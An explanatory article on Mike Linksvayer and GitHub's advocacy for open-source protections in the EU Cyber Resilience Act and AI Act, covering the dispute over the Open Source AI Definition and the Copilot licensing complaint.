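# Mike Linksvayer's advocacy for open-source protections in AI regulation

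## Mike Linksvayer's career and what counts as open AI

Mike Linksvayer leads policy at GitHub, a website where programmers store, review and share code. He and his colleagues have spent several years asking lawmakers in Brussels and Washington to protect open-source developers in new rules on software and artificial intelligence. Open-source work is released on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. GitHub mainly argues that legal duties should fall on the businesses that sell or deploy a finished product, and that the law should mostly leave alone the people who publish code or AI models for others to build on.

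The case for open-source protections depends on what counts as open, which is rarely an issue for ordinary software. A program is open source if its source code is public under a suitable licence. An AI model is made from code, data and a great deal of computation, and its developer can publish some parts and withhold the rest. A law that regulates "open" AI less strictly therefore needs to define which parts must be public.

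### Career, employer and bylines

Linksvayer earned an economics degree from the University of Illinois and founded Bitzi with Gordon Mohr in 2001. Bitzi ran a website where volunteers described and rated digital files, and it published the catalogue under an open licence. In April 2003 he became chief technology officer of Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes free standard licences for texts, images and other works. He became vice president in April 2007 and a part-time senior fellow in 2012. In 2013 he joined the board of Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces their licences. He has worked at GitHub since 2015. According to the OECD's 2021 speaker biography, *Mike Linksvayer*, he led open-source compliance there (making sure a company honours the licences of the code it uses) before he led developer policy.

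His title has since become more senior. *GitHub's vision on AI, open source, and the new frontier of innovation*, a Tech Wire Asia interview from November 2023, lists him as vice president of developer policy. The most recent biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Mike Linksvayer* from September 2025, lists him as Vice President of Policy. It also describes him as a former executive director of Creative Commons, which looks like a mistake. The OECD biography lists him only as vice president and chief technology officer there, and other people ran the organisation throughout his time.

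Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, when it bought the company for $7.5 billion, according to PodRocket's *GitHub CEO*. GitHub earns money from developers who publish and build on its platform, and it sells an AI coding assistant, Copilot. Rules that exempt publishers of code and models are therefore good for its business, whatever their other merits.

Linksvayer's byline appears on a 2022 essay on AI for the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. It also appears on GitHub's *Developers still need the right to challenge junk patents*, which Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, dates to 24 November 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists the 2025 paper *Calibrating Openness in AI* among his articles, but the paper's page on its site has no byline.

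Much of the rest appeared under colleagues' names. Peter Cihon, then on the policy team, wrote GitHub's post presenting a 2023 coalition paper on the EU AI Act. Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer, spoke for the company to Tech Brew (2024) about European and Californian AI law and the effort to define open source. Margaret Tucker signed the team's autumn 2026 bulletin, *Developer policy update* (Tucker, 2026). Other texts use only "we". Linksvayer heads the function that produced these documents, so he presumably agrees with most of them, but a GitHub filing is evidence of GitHub's position, not his.

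### Models, systems and how the EU makes a law

A bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages could download OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The download contains the weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The AI model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights to turn input text into output text.

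To turn the model into a chatbot, the bank still needs software to run it on its servers, a connection to its mortgage documents, a chat window and probably a filter that blocks any promise of a loan. The model and these additions together make up the AI system. Anything the bank built it from is an AI component, whether a code library, a dataset or the model itself. Ai2, which may not know that the bank is using its model, is the upstream developer, and the bank is the downstream one. If the chatbot misleads a customer about interest rates, GitHub's general position is that legal responsibility should fall first on the bank, which chose the use and controls the finished system.

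EU law makes the same distinction in different terms. The AI Act defines an AI system by its function, as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The French consultancy inno³ points out that the Act describes open-source general-purpose models separately, by their licence and by the publication of their weights, architecture and information on use, a list that does not include training data.

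Much of the record consists of letters about drafts because of how the EU makes laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each draft amendments. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in sessions called trilogues to reach a compromise, and the law passes only if Parliament and the Council approve the same wording. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state. During trilogues, negotiators can narrow or remove an open-source exemption that appeared in one institution's version. They can also put it in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, instead of in an article, which is binding.

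### The 2022 essay for the Open Source Initiative

Linksvayer set out his own thinking in September 2022, before most of this lobbying began, in an essay titled *OSI's Deep Dive is an essential discussion on the future of AI*. He contributed it to Deep Dive: AI, a series of podcasts and discussions run by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) with GitHub as a sponsor, and OSI labelled it "sponsor opinion". OSI's *Deep Dive* archive dates the essay to 29 September. On 10 October, OSI followed it with a recorded conversation about AI between Linksvayer and its executive director, Stefano Maffulli. The essay is the better guide to Linksvayer's views because he wrote all of it.

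Much of it describes how much AI already depended on open work. The main tools for training models, such as PyTorch, were open source, and the training text came from Wikipedia and large public scrapes of the web. Developers had also begun to publish trained models for others to adapt, which Linksvayer compared to the libraries and packages that programmers use to build ordinary software. He expected an "explosion" of models used this way, and warned that it would bring new security problems because a model is harder to inspect than code. The forecast proved correct. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

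In the passage most relevant to his later work, Linksvayer called open-source licences "privately created regulatory carve-outs". Copyright law forbids copying by default, and a licence is a private way to permit it. He suggested that AI might prompt activists to argue about public regulation as well as defend these carve-outs. GitHub's policy team did something close to this over the next three years.

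Linksvayer noted that drafts of the EU AI Act already referred to open-source AI, although nobody had agreed on what the term meant. He asked whether a pretrained model could ever be "its own preferred form for modification". The phrase comes from the GNU General Public License, which defines source code as the form of a work that a programmer would prefer to edit. For ordinary software, that is the source rather than the compiled program, but the answer is less clear for models. Most people who adapt a model train the existing weights a little further without using the original data, which suggests that the weights are the source. But someone who wants to find out why a model has a certain bias, or to remove a poisoned document and retrain the model from scratch, needs the data.

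He also asked how much of what goes into a model must carry an open licence, and what to do when the training set contains personal information. The essay answers none of these questions. It notes, without endorsing either practice, that EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, used ordinary open-source licences for its models, while other developers let people use, modify and share their models only if they avoided uses the licence named as unethical.

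### Three axes and three baselines

Three years later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) offered a way to sort the cases. It measures a release along three axes instead of a single scale from closed to open. Materials are the weights, code, data, and documentation that the developer publishes. Permissions are what others may do with them. Production context is how the work is made and maintained, including whether outsiders can take part or only receive a finished file.

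The paper then defines three baselines: publicly available weights, open weights and open-source AI. The first two differ in the permissions they grant. Kleinschmidt (2026) used nearly the same labels in a June 2026 lecture, *Open vs. Closed Models*. In the lecture, open weights come with unrestricted use and the right to modify and share, while open source adds the data and the training pipeline. Under those definitions, weights that anyone can download but that come with a list of forbidden uses are only publicly available.

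Three releases show how the sorting works.

| Release | Materials | Permissions | Production context | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Weights, data and code | Licence forbids listed uses | Large volunteer research collaboration | Publicly available weights |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Weights and code to run them | Any purpose, under Apache 2.0 | Developed inside OpenAI | Open weights |
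| OLMo 3 (2025) | Weights, data, training code, documentation | No meaningful limits | Non-profit lab that publishes its whole pipeline | Open-source AI |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts BLOOM, built by a research collaboration called BigScience, among models whose weights, data and code are all available, subject to restrictions on use. Its "responsible AI" licence, listed in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) as OpenRAIL-M, rules out purposes such as giving medical advice. OSI's definition of open-source software has never allowed such restrictions. BLOOM is therefore at the lowest baseline, even though it came with far more material than gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI did not release. Whether a model can be audited depends on the first axis, not the baseline.

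Other classifiers label the same releases differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls Meta's Llama 4 "open-weight" because people can download it. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* also counts Llama 4's weights as open for access, but gives its licence one point out of three, while gpt-oss-120b and OLMo 3 each get three. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes gpt-oss as "partially open", a step below open weights. These differences matter when the terms are used in laws or lobbying. On 24 July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US administration against premature restrictions on open models. The Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote* responded that sound policy needs precision about what "openness" means.

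The 2025 paper's recommendations are fairly modest. It says that open weights are enough as a baseline to spread the technology, that light documentation makes audits possible, and that public money can pay for complete releases where science needs them. It treats whether AI "should be open" as a badly posed question because different degrees of openness serve different ends. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) take a similar approach in a law review article that assesses openness component by component. They stress that the components depend on one another, which complicates any rule that treats each one alone. GitHub had made a simpler version of the distinction in 2024, when it told the US government that open-source AI involves code and other components as well as weights. It described this position in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*.

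The paper gives copyright special weight. It argues that open models depend most directly on broad access to training data, so the rules on copying works for training largely determine who can build such models. Presumably this is because a rich company can buy licences and a secretive one can decline to say what it used, while a developer who publishes a dataset shows every rightsholder exactly what is in it. Publishing the dataset also distributes copies, which needs a legal basis separate from the one for training.

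Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes two exceptions in European copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. One covers research organisations and heritage institutions doing scientific research. The other covers anyone, for any purpose, but rightsholders can opt out of it. Both allow copying works for analysis, but neither is a general licence to republish the collection. Open Future finds that publicly funded European consortia building open-source language models are running into these constraints.

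### The dispute over OSI's definition

OSI gave its own answer to Linksvayer's 2022 questions in October 2024, when it published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires developers to release a system's weights and the code used to train and run it. It is less strict about data, asking for "sufficiently detailed data information" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* notes that this does not necessarily include the complete training data.

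Software Freedom Conservancy objected within days. Bradley Kuhn, its policy fellow, argued that the definition erodes the meaning of "open source" because the public cannot reproduce the process that built the system without the training sets. On this view, a description of the data cannot replace the data, just as a description of source code cannot replace the code. Kuhn also thought OSI had moved too fast on a technology the community did not yet understand.

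OSI replied that requiring developers to release all their training data would shut out whole fields and confine open-source AI to a niche. Hospitals may lawfully train a diagnostic model on patient records that they could never publish. Copyright exceptions often permit training on a work but not redistributing it. OSI therefore sorted data by what the law allows. Developers must share the data they can, say where to obtain data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail any data that must stay private.

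Considerable evidence supports the objection. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that researchers working with open weights often lack the training data, an account of how it was curated and the details of later training, and so hold "only the finished artifact". OSI's definition would close only part of that gap. OLMo also weakens the claim that full release is impractical, since Ai2 has published complete training sets for capable general-purpose language models. But OLMo doesn't resolve the hospital case, where OSI's argument is hard to answer. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* offers one way out by reserving "fully open source" for releases with complete data and treating compliance with OSI's definition as a separate category. The two organisations' main disagreement is over whether the unqualified term should be reserved for the stricter standard,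 and legislators who exempt "open source" have to choose which standard to apply.

Linksvayer has ties to both sides. He sat on the Conservancy's board, and his employer sponsored the OSI series that led to the definition. Neither tie is evidence of his position on the 2024 text. The 2025 paper's remarks about light documentation and publicly funded full releases are about what policy should encourage, and they are consistent with either definition.

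### The complaint about Copilot

Critics also dispute GitHub's standing as a defender of open source, and their main complaint is also about training data. Copilot, which GitHub introduced in 2021, suggests code as a programmer types. It first ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code, much of it from GitHub. Most open-source licences let anyone reuse code on conditions, usually that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Some, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. Copilot suggested code without including copyright notices or licence terms.

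In June 2022 Software Freedom Conservancy cited Copilot among its reasons for leaving GitHub and urged other projects to follow. That November anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that Copilot reproduced licensed code without the required attribution, violating both the licences and a US statute against removing copyright notices.

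GitHub has defended both how Copilot was trained and what it produces. Its then chief executive, Nat Friedman, said in 2021 that training a model on public data is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. If that is right, the licence conditions don't apply to training. GitHub also said that Copilot generates new suggestions from patterns it has learned and seldom repeats existing code at length, and it added a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. In court, GitHub and Microsoft argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot had copied any of their code. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about copyright notices because the plaintiffs had not shown identical copies, but let the claim for breach of open-source licences go ahead. The plaintiffs appealed the dismissal.

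Linksvayer's 2022 essay came out between the Conservancy's protest and the lawsuit. He named Copilot first in a list of tools that promised to reduce programmers' drudgery, and did not address the licensing complaint. The fair-use defence and the 2025 paper's case for broad access to training data both favour freer use of data for training and suit GitHub commercially, but they are separate claims. A small non-profit that trains an open model needs access to data at least as much as Microsoft does, and a programmer can support that access while believing that a product that repeats licensed code should credit it.

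Free-software advocates have other quarrels with the company. *What's Wrong with GitHub?* (Bachmeyer and Stallman, September 2026) accused it of undermining software freedom through its policies. Richard Stallman launched the free-software movement in the 1980s while working at an AI laboratory. Linksvayer wrote at the start of his 2022 essay that this was "no coincidence", because people have sought to build AI throughout the history of computing.

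## Open-source software and commercial products in the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a law about ordinary software, has been the fullest test of GitHub's preferred rule for AI, that legal duties should fall on whoever sells the finished product. The act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to web browsers. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the final text dates from October 2024.

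A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, design the product to meet the Act's requirements, document how it did so and attach the CE mark, the label showing that a product complies with EU product law. It must then handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue.

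Nearly all of these products contain open-source code. The Commission meant from the start to exempt open source outside "commercial activity", but EU product law counts some free supply as commercial, such as a free phone app that makes money from its users' data. An open-source library may have a volunteer author, a corporate sponsor, contributors on company salaries and a foundation that sells technical support, all at once.

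### The two posts of 2023

GitHub published two posts on the proposal while Parliament was working on it. Plushcap, a catalogue, credits both to Linksvayer, though both use "we" to mean the company. The attribution is probably right, because Plushcap credits a later post to Felix Reda, GitHub's director of developer policy, and that matches the byline on GitHub's own site.

GitHub's March post, *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works*, welcomed the law's aim but asked for a different exemption, covering open source that is "not offered as a paid or monetized product". The exemption would then depend on how the software is supplied rather than how it was made, so a project could accept grants or contributions from salaried developers without losing it.

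By July a draft was before Parliament's industry committee, and GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* named three faults in it:

- Donations did not count as commercial "unless such donations are made by commercial entities and are recurring in nature".
- A project was generally commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and they or their employers controlled which changes went in.
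- Manufacturers had to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, with fuller details within 72, even if no patch existed.

Linksvayer's summary of the rule on contributors was broader than the draft. He wrote that any project would have to comply if a company employee had commit rights, the power to accept changes into the code, but the draft referred to the *main* contributors. He predicted that projects would ban company employees and that companies would ban their staff from contributing. This is still plausible, because a project could become subject to the rule if one busy volunteer left and company employees became its main contributors.

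The committee approved its text on 19 July. FOSS Force's *Bad News for Open Source EU Committee Approves the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) listed the Apache Software Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation and the Linux Foundation alongside GitHub among the objectors. Linksvayer's post had already noted that the Council's version suited open source better. GitHub was therefore one of several objectors when the negotiators rewrote these passages, and how much it contributed to the changes is hard to measure.

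### One library, three situations

If a software company gave €500 a month to a programmer who maintains a library for unpacking compressed files, the committee's draft could have classed the programmer as a manufacturer because the donation was recurring and came from a company. The programmer would then have had to write a risk assessment and attach a CE mark. The draft also exempted developers "contributing individually", but this might not have covered the programmer, because publishing and running a project is more than contributing.

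The final law dropped the exception for corporate donors. Its recitals say that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial, and that how people finance development is irrelevant. But they also list donations above a product's costs as a possible sign of commerce, which left some doubt. The Commission addressed this in guidance of July 2026, which the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. Unless donating is in effect the price of access, a donation link does not show an intent to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs, so a sponsored programmer has no obligations under the Act.

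If most of the library's committers worked for one firm, the draft would generally have treated the project as commercial, even if the firm earned nothing from it. Under the final text, contributions from companies alone do not make a project commercial, and the Act applies to a component only if its original manufacturer monetises it. The firm is a manufacturer if it sells the library, but it probably has the lighter duties of an open-source software steward if it gives the library away and builds it into its own products.

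A router maker that ships the library is a manufacturer under both the draft and the final law. It must check the library before using it, for instance by reviewing its history of security updates or searching public databases of known flaws. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, repair its own product, and share the code for any fix it has written. The draft put these steps in a recital, and the final law puts them in Article 13. GitHub has most reason to like this part of the Act, because it requires the company that profits from the library to contribute to its upkeep.

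So the final law corrected the rules on donations and on company contributors, though only in recitals.

The reporting deadlines stayed in the Act. Linksvayer objected to them because they conflicted with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which only people who can help fix a flaw are told about it until a patch is ready. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The draft was less risky than the post implied, because it covered only flaws that attackers were already using and required ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to share unpatched ones on a need-to-know basis. But even when one criminal group knows about a flaw, it is still worth keeping secret from others.

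The final law keeps the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines. It lets the national cybersecurity team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries, including when a coordinated disclosure is under way. A 2026 Commission regulation sets the conditions for such a delay, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The manufacturer must still tell the authorities before a patch exists, so the negotiators only partly addressed this objection.

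### Stewards and the first months of reporting

The steward was a new legal category that was not in the committee's draft. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Foundations are the obvious example, and companies can also qualify, but individuals cannot.

A steward must write and document a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in projects that it helps develop. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for that development. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines for any breach of the Act. Regular funding from manufacturers that use a component counts as a sign that the project is meant for commercial use, which helps to make the organisation behind it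 a steward.

Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Sources differ on when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's factsheet lists them as users of the reporting platform but gives no separate date for them. The *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, gives December 2027 as the start of their duties. The later date seems more likely to be correct, because the September 2026 date applies to the manufacturers' duty in Article 14, and the stewards' duty comes from Article 24.

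The platform opened on time (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), but it was basic. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a stocktaking for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, found that companies had to type their reports by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files. Voluntary reporting was not available at launch. The EU had published no harmonised standards, the technical specifications that let a manufacturer presume it complies, and it had no scheme for certifying the security of open-source components. Nobody yet knows whether the 24-hour rule causes leaks of unpatched flaws or speeds up repairs. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due by September 2028.

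The law may affect maintainers even where it does not bind them. A router maker that has to vouch for its components, for example, will write to the people who made them. In GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers*, from December 2024, Reda warned that companies would send "requests phrased as demands" to overworked maintainers, who would spend hours with lawyers only to learn that they had no obligation. In a later interview with the Eclipse Foundation, Reda advised maintainers not to panic at such a letter. Fermigier lists the question of who pays maintainers as still open.

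### The case for a test of control

Parliament's committee looked at who controls a project because, if an open licence were enough for an exemption, a software company could avoid its security duties simply by adopting one. The company could write a program entirely with its own staff, refuse outside changes to the official version and earn its money from related business. Customers would still depend on the program as they do on any product. The draft was aimed at this kind of vendor when it mentioned projects "developed by a single organisation" that earns revenue from related use.

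Measuring control also makes sense if the aim is to get flaws fixed, because whoever accepts changes to the code can accept a patch. The draft's weakness was that it treated control as evidence of commercial activity. A firm that let its engineers maintain a shared library would have taken on a manufacturer's duties, and could have avoided them by withdrawing the engineers.

The final law addresses single-vendor software through a broad concept of monetisation. Supply can count as commercial if the vendor charges more than cost for support, uses the software as a platform to sell other services, or requires personal data for most purposes other than security. The Commission's guidance narrows this somewhat. According to Orrick, free software is not placed on the market merely because users can buy support separately, or because the company offers it as a "community version" almost identical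 to a paid one. The company is only a steward for the free version.

The vendor therefore has a manufacturer's duties towards paying customers but faces no fines over nearly the same code used by everyone else. The legal basis for this is uncertain. Fermigier notes that the English text defines a steward as someone "other than a manufacturer", which seems to bar a company from being both. The French text seems to bar it only for the same product. The guidance, which is not binding, allows a company to hold both roles for two editions of one program, though neither text clearly permits this. The committee's worry was legitimate, and the final law only partly addresses it.

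The guidance does still use control over development and releases, but to determine who is responsible for an open-source project. This protects people who only contribute code.

### Code-hosting platforms

GitHub also had a direct stake in the text. The March 2023 post warned that the law might treat code-hosting sites as distributors, although the EU's Copyright Directive had explicitly exempted them from its rules for platforms. A distributor under the Act must check that each product has the CE mark and the required documents, and must stop supplying a product it has reason to think fails the requirements. A site where anyone can upload code could hardly operate that way.

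A recital in the committee's draft stated that hosting open-source software does not by itself put it on the market, and that most code-hosting platforms are not distributors. This may be why the July post did not list platforms among the draft's faults. The final law keeps this protection in a recital and treats a platform as a distributor only if the platform itself supplies the software commercially. Hosting can count towards being a steward, but a steward must also support specific projects and keep them viable, which a general-purpose host does not obviously do.

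The exemption is easy to defend because small non-profit code hosts need it as much as GitHub does. GitHub also had a commercial interest in its wider campaign. Corporate sponsors can pay maintainers through a GitHub service, and much of GitHub's business comes from salaried developers working on open projects.

### The precedent for AI

In their 2023 paper on the AI Act, GitHub and its coalition partners took three rules from the drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. The first two exempt supplying open-source software non-commercially and developing it in the open. The third places legal duties on whoever builds an open-source component into a commercial product.

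The directive, which passed alongside the Act in October 2024, lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. It does not apply to free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product and the software is defective, the manufacturer is liable and the software's author is not. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat AI systems, like other software, as products.

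These rules make sense for the bank whose mortgage chatbot runs on OLMo 3. If the chatbot misstates an interest rate, the bank, unlike Ai2, can connect it to the correct figures, block answers on that subject or send the customer to an employee.

The comparison weakens when the fault is in the model. The router maker can fix the faulty lines in the library and send the patch to the maintainer, who can merge it for everybody. If the bank finds that its chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write in broken English, it has no faulty lines to fix, because the model consists of billions of weights. The bank can train the model further, but this may hide the problem instead of removing it, or may disturb something else, and the bank can check the result only by sampling answers. Ai2 cannot simply merge the retrained weights as it would a patch, so the next firm to download OLMo 3 starts with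 the same fault. Linksvayer warned in 2022 that models are harder to inspect than code.

This does not show that the duties should fall on upstream developers. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet has even fewer ways to repair it. But a developer that releases only the weights is the only one with the training data that might explain the fault, which is a good reason to ask it for at least some documentation.

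A harder problem arises when there is no downstream firm. The Act protects a product's users against attackers, and there is nearly always a manufacturer between the open-source author and those users. But someone who wants to break into computers can download a capable model and use it directly, with no manufacturer involved. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models only four to five months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and says the downloadable versions come with "no safeguards and no gatekeeper". The paper uses this to argue against hiding public-sector code, since flaws in code call for faster patching, and does not propose regulating weights. The finding is still a problem for a rule that places every duty downstream. Patching is also less useful here than it is for a library, because an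 attacker with a useful model has no reason to update it, as honest users of a flawed library would.

The software rules are also based on the assumption that upstream developers are short of money and staff. This is true of many library maintainers and some AI research groups, but not of OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b. For organisations with more capacity, the final Act includes the category of steward, which has some obligations even though it sells nothing. The coalition drew its three rules from drafts of the Act, before that category became law.

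## Open components and foundation models in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act fall on the "provider", whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under their own name. If a bank offers a mortgage chatbot built on a model from a laboratory like Ai2, the bank is the chatbot's provider. GitHub and its partners spent much of 2022 and 2023 arguing that the laboratory should not become a provider too just by publishing the model.

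### From systems to general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 draft regulated AI systems. It banned a few practices, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and required chatbot providers to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. It mentioned models only in passing. Recital 60 listed suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" among the third parties who should cooperate with the provider of a finished system. A developer who posted a model online had no direct duties unless they also built a regulated system.

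In 2022 the Council began to add rules for "general purpose AI systems", which perform widely useful functions such as translation or answering questions. Its draft covered these systems however the developer supplied them, "including as open source software". It also covered pre-trained models that the user would still fine-tune, or train further for a particular task. Many of the requirements came from the list for high-risk systems. A research group that posted a language model could therefore have faced many of the same requirements as the maker of a recruitment system, without knowing what anyone would use the model for.

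### GitHub's 2022 paper

GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated 20 October, disputed the premise. It divided the software behind an AI system into six layers, from the management of training computers up to the interface that a user sees. The model is one layer, and GitHub argued that nobody can put an AI system into service with a model alone. It made five requests:

- a recital saying that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems
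- confirmation that code-sharing platforms, including GitHub, are not distributors of AI systems
- a research exemption that covers sharing open-source code and models
- removal of the Council's sentence on pre-trained models
- an exemption for open-source AI until someone supplies it as a high-risk system or for payment

The technical claim is correct, but users can easily add the missing layers because the programs that run models are free and work with many models. The proposed recital would have exempted every set of weights, however capable, as long as the developer left users to install the other layers.

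GitHub asked for only a partial exemption. It accepted that high-risk systems should comply even if they were free, and it did not want companies to open-source a system just to escape the law. For harm traced to a model, it relied on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a provider's fault had caused an AI system's output. GitHub expected this to encourage system builders to use well-documented models. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

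Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, made a broader case in a Brussels speech in February 2023, which GitHub published as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*. He said that open-source developers "should be exempt from the AI Act" and that the burden should fall on "entities shipping products". He described the developers as often volunteers, without big budgets or compliance departments. His main example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, fits this description poorly, because it had cost over €500,000 to train and the Munich researchers who released it had support from backers including two companies.

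The 2022 paper is unsigned, and the later coalition texts carry only organisations' names, so Linksvayer's own view of each request is not on record.

### The April 2023 letter

By March 2023 Parliament was considering an open-source exemption close to the one GitHub wanted. It covered "free and open source AI components", a term that included models and data, unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. Posting a component in an open repository would not count as placing it on the market. But the exemption's final sentence excluded general-purpose models.

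Eight organisations asked Parliament's negotiators to delete that sentence before a vote planned for 26 April. Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, which contains the text of their letter, lists them as GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, OpenForum Europe, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. The organisations accepted the other limits, including that the Act would fully cover commercially deployed systems.

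Their main example was an EleutherAI research project that had released 16 language models, each with 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Researchers use these to study how a model's behaviour develops. If every checkpoint needed its own entry in the EU's database, the project would require 2,464 registrations.

The number shows how badly a product register suits this kind of research, but it counts every checkpoint as a separate model. Parliament could have let EleutherAI register the whole family once, which would have removed most of the paperwork without exempting any general-purpose model. The letter's argument about conformity assessment was stronger, because assessment would have taken up the time of a non-profit that released its models for study and did not deploy them.

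### The July 2023 coalition paper

In June, Parliament adopted a position that kept the exclusion, reworded it to cover "foundation models", and listed duties for their providers in Article 28b. Six of the eight organisations responded in July with a joint paper for the trilogue negotiators, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, published on EleutherAI's site. The signatories were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future.

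They made five recommendations. The Act should define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining. It should say that collaborating on open components and publishing them does not make developers subject to the Act. It should create a central AI Office that works with open-source groups. The research exemption should allow limited testing in real conditions, so that a laboratory could put a demonstration online and let outsiders look for faults. Finally, the duties on foundation models should vary with how developers build and supply them.

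The last recommendation came from four objections to Article 28b:

- **Quality management.** The coalition called this the biggest obstacle, because such a system normally presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. A volunteer project has neither.
- **Independent auditors.** Developers might have to hire specialists, although anyone can already examine an open model.
- **Energy logging.** Open collaborations often train on borrowed computers, and only the owner of the machines can measure their consumption accurately.
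- **Ten-year records.** An informal group may have nobody to keep them. EleutherAI had no legal existence for almost three years.

The coalition therefore proposed two tiers of duties. Baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. The other duties would apply only to models supplied commercially, or to models in service above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The proposal was somewhat inconsistent, because its baseline included the risk assessment paragraph that had prompted the complaint about auditors.

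GitHub conceded far more here than it had in 2022, when it argued that a model was not a regulated object and that liability law could deal with general-purpose models. It now accepted that some foundation models needed duties of their own, and agreed with its partners that a number of Parliament's requirements were "justified". Paul Keller, presenting the paper in Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), stressed that it did not call for a "full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

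It is less clear how much the concession would have burdened open developers. The baseline applied only to models put into service or made available on the market, and the coalition also wanted a rule that posting a component in a public repository counted as neither. On a literal reading, EleutherAI could have posted its 16 models without taking on any obligations. Keller notes that "made available on the market" implies commercial activity, and commercial suppliers would also have had to meet the upper tier's requirements. That would have left mainly providers of free services, such as a university with a public chatbot, subject to the baseline alone.

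Treating foundation models as separate from "components" could avoid this result, because the repository rule would then not protect them. That would fit Keller's statement that the coalition was not seeking a full exemption, but the coalition's paper counts models among the components. The negotiators would have had to choose between a real baseline for published models and the freedom to publish them without duties.

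### What the final Act requires

The final Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, on banned practices, or Article 50, on transparency. The exemption covers little because those categories contain nearly all the systems that have duties under the Act. An open-source spam filter, for example, is exempt but would have had no duties anyway. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exemption has "little practical effect".

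The exemption is more useful for models. The European Commission's *Article 53* generally requires a provider to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence and published materials meet the Act's test for open models. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that open providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

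The Act still requires every developer of a general-purpose model, open or closed, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Recital 104 gives the reason that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. This missing information separates open weights from open-source AI, and the Act makes developers disclose part of it. Ai2 already publishes its training data, so a summary should be easy to write, but a company that releases only weights has to disclose something it would otherwise keep private.

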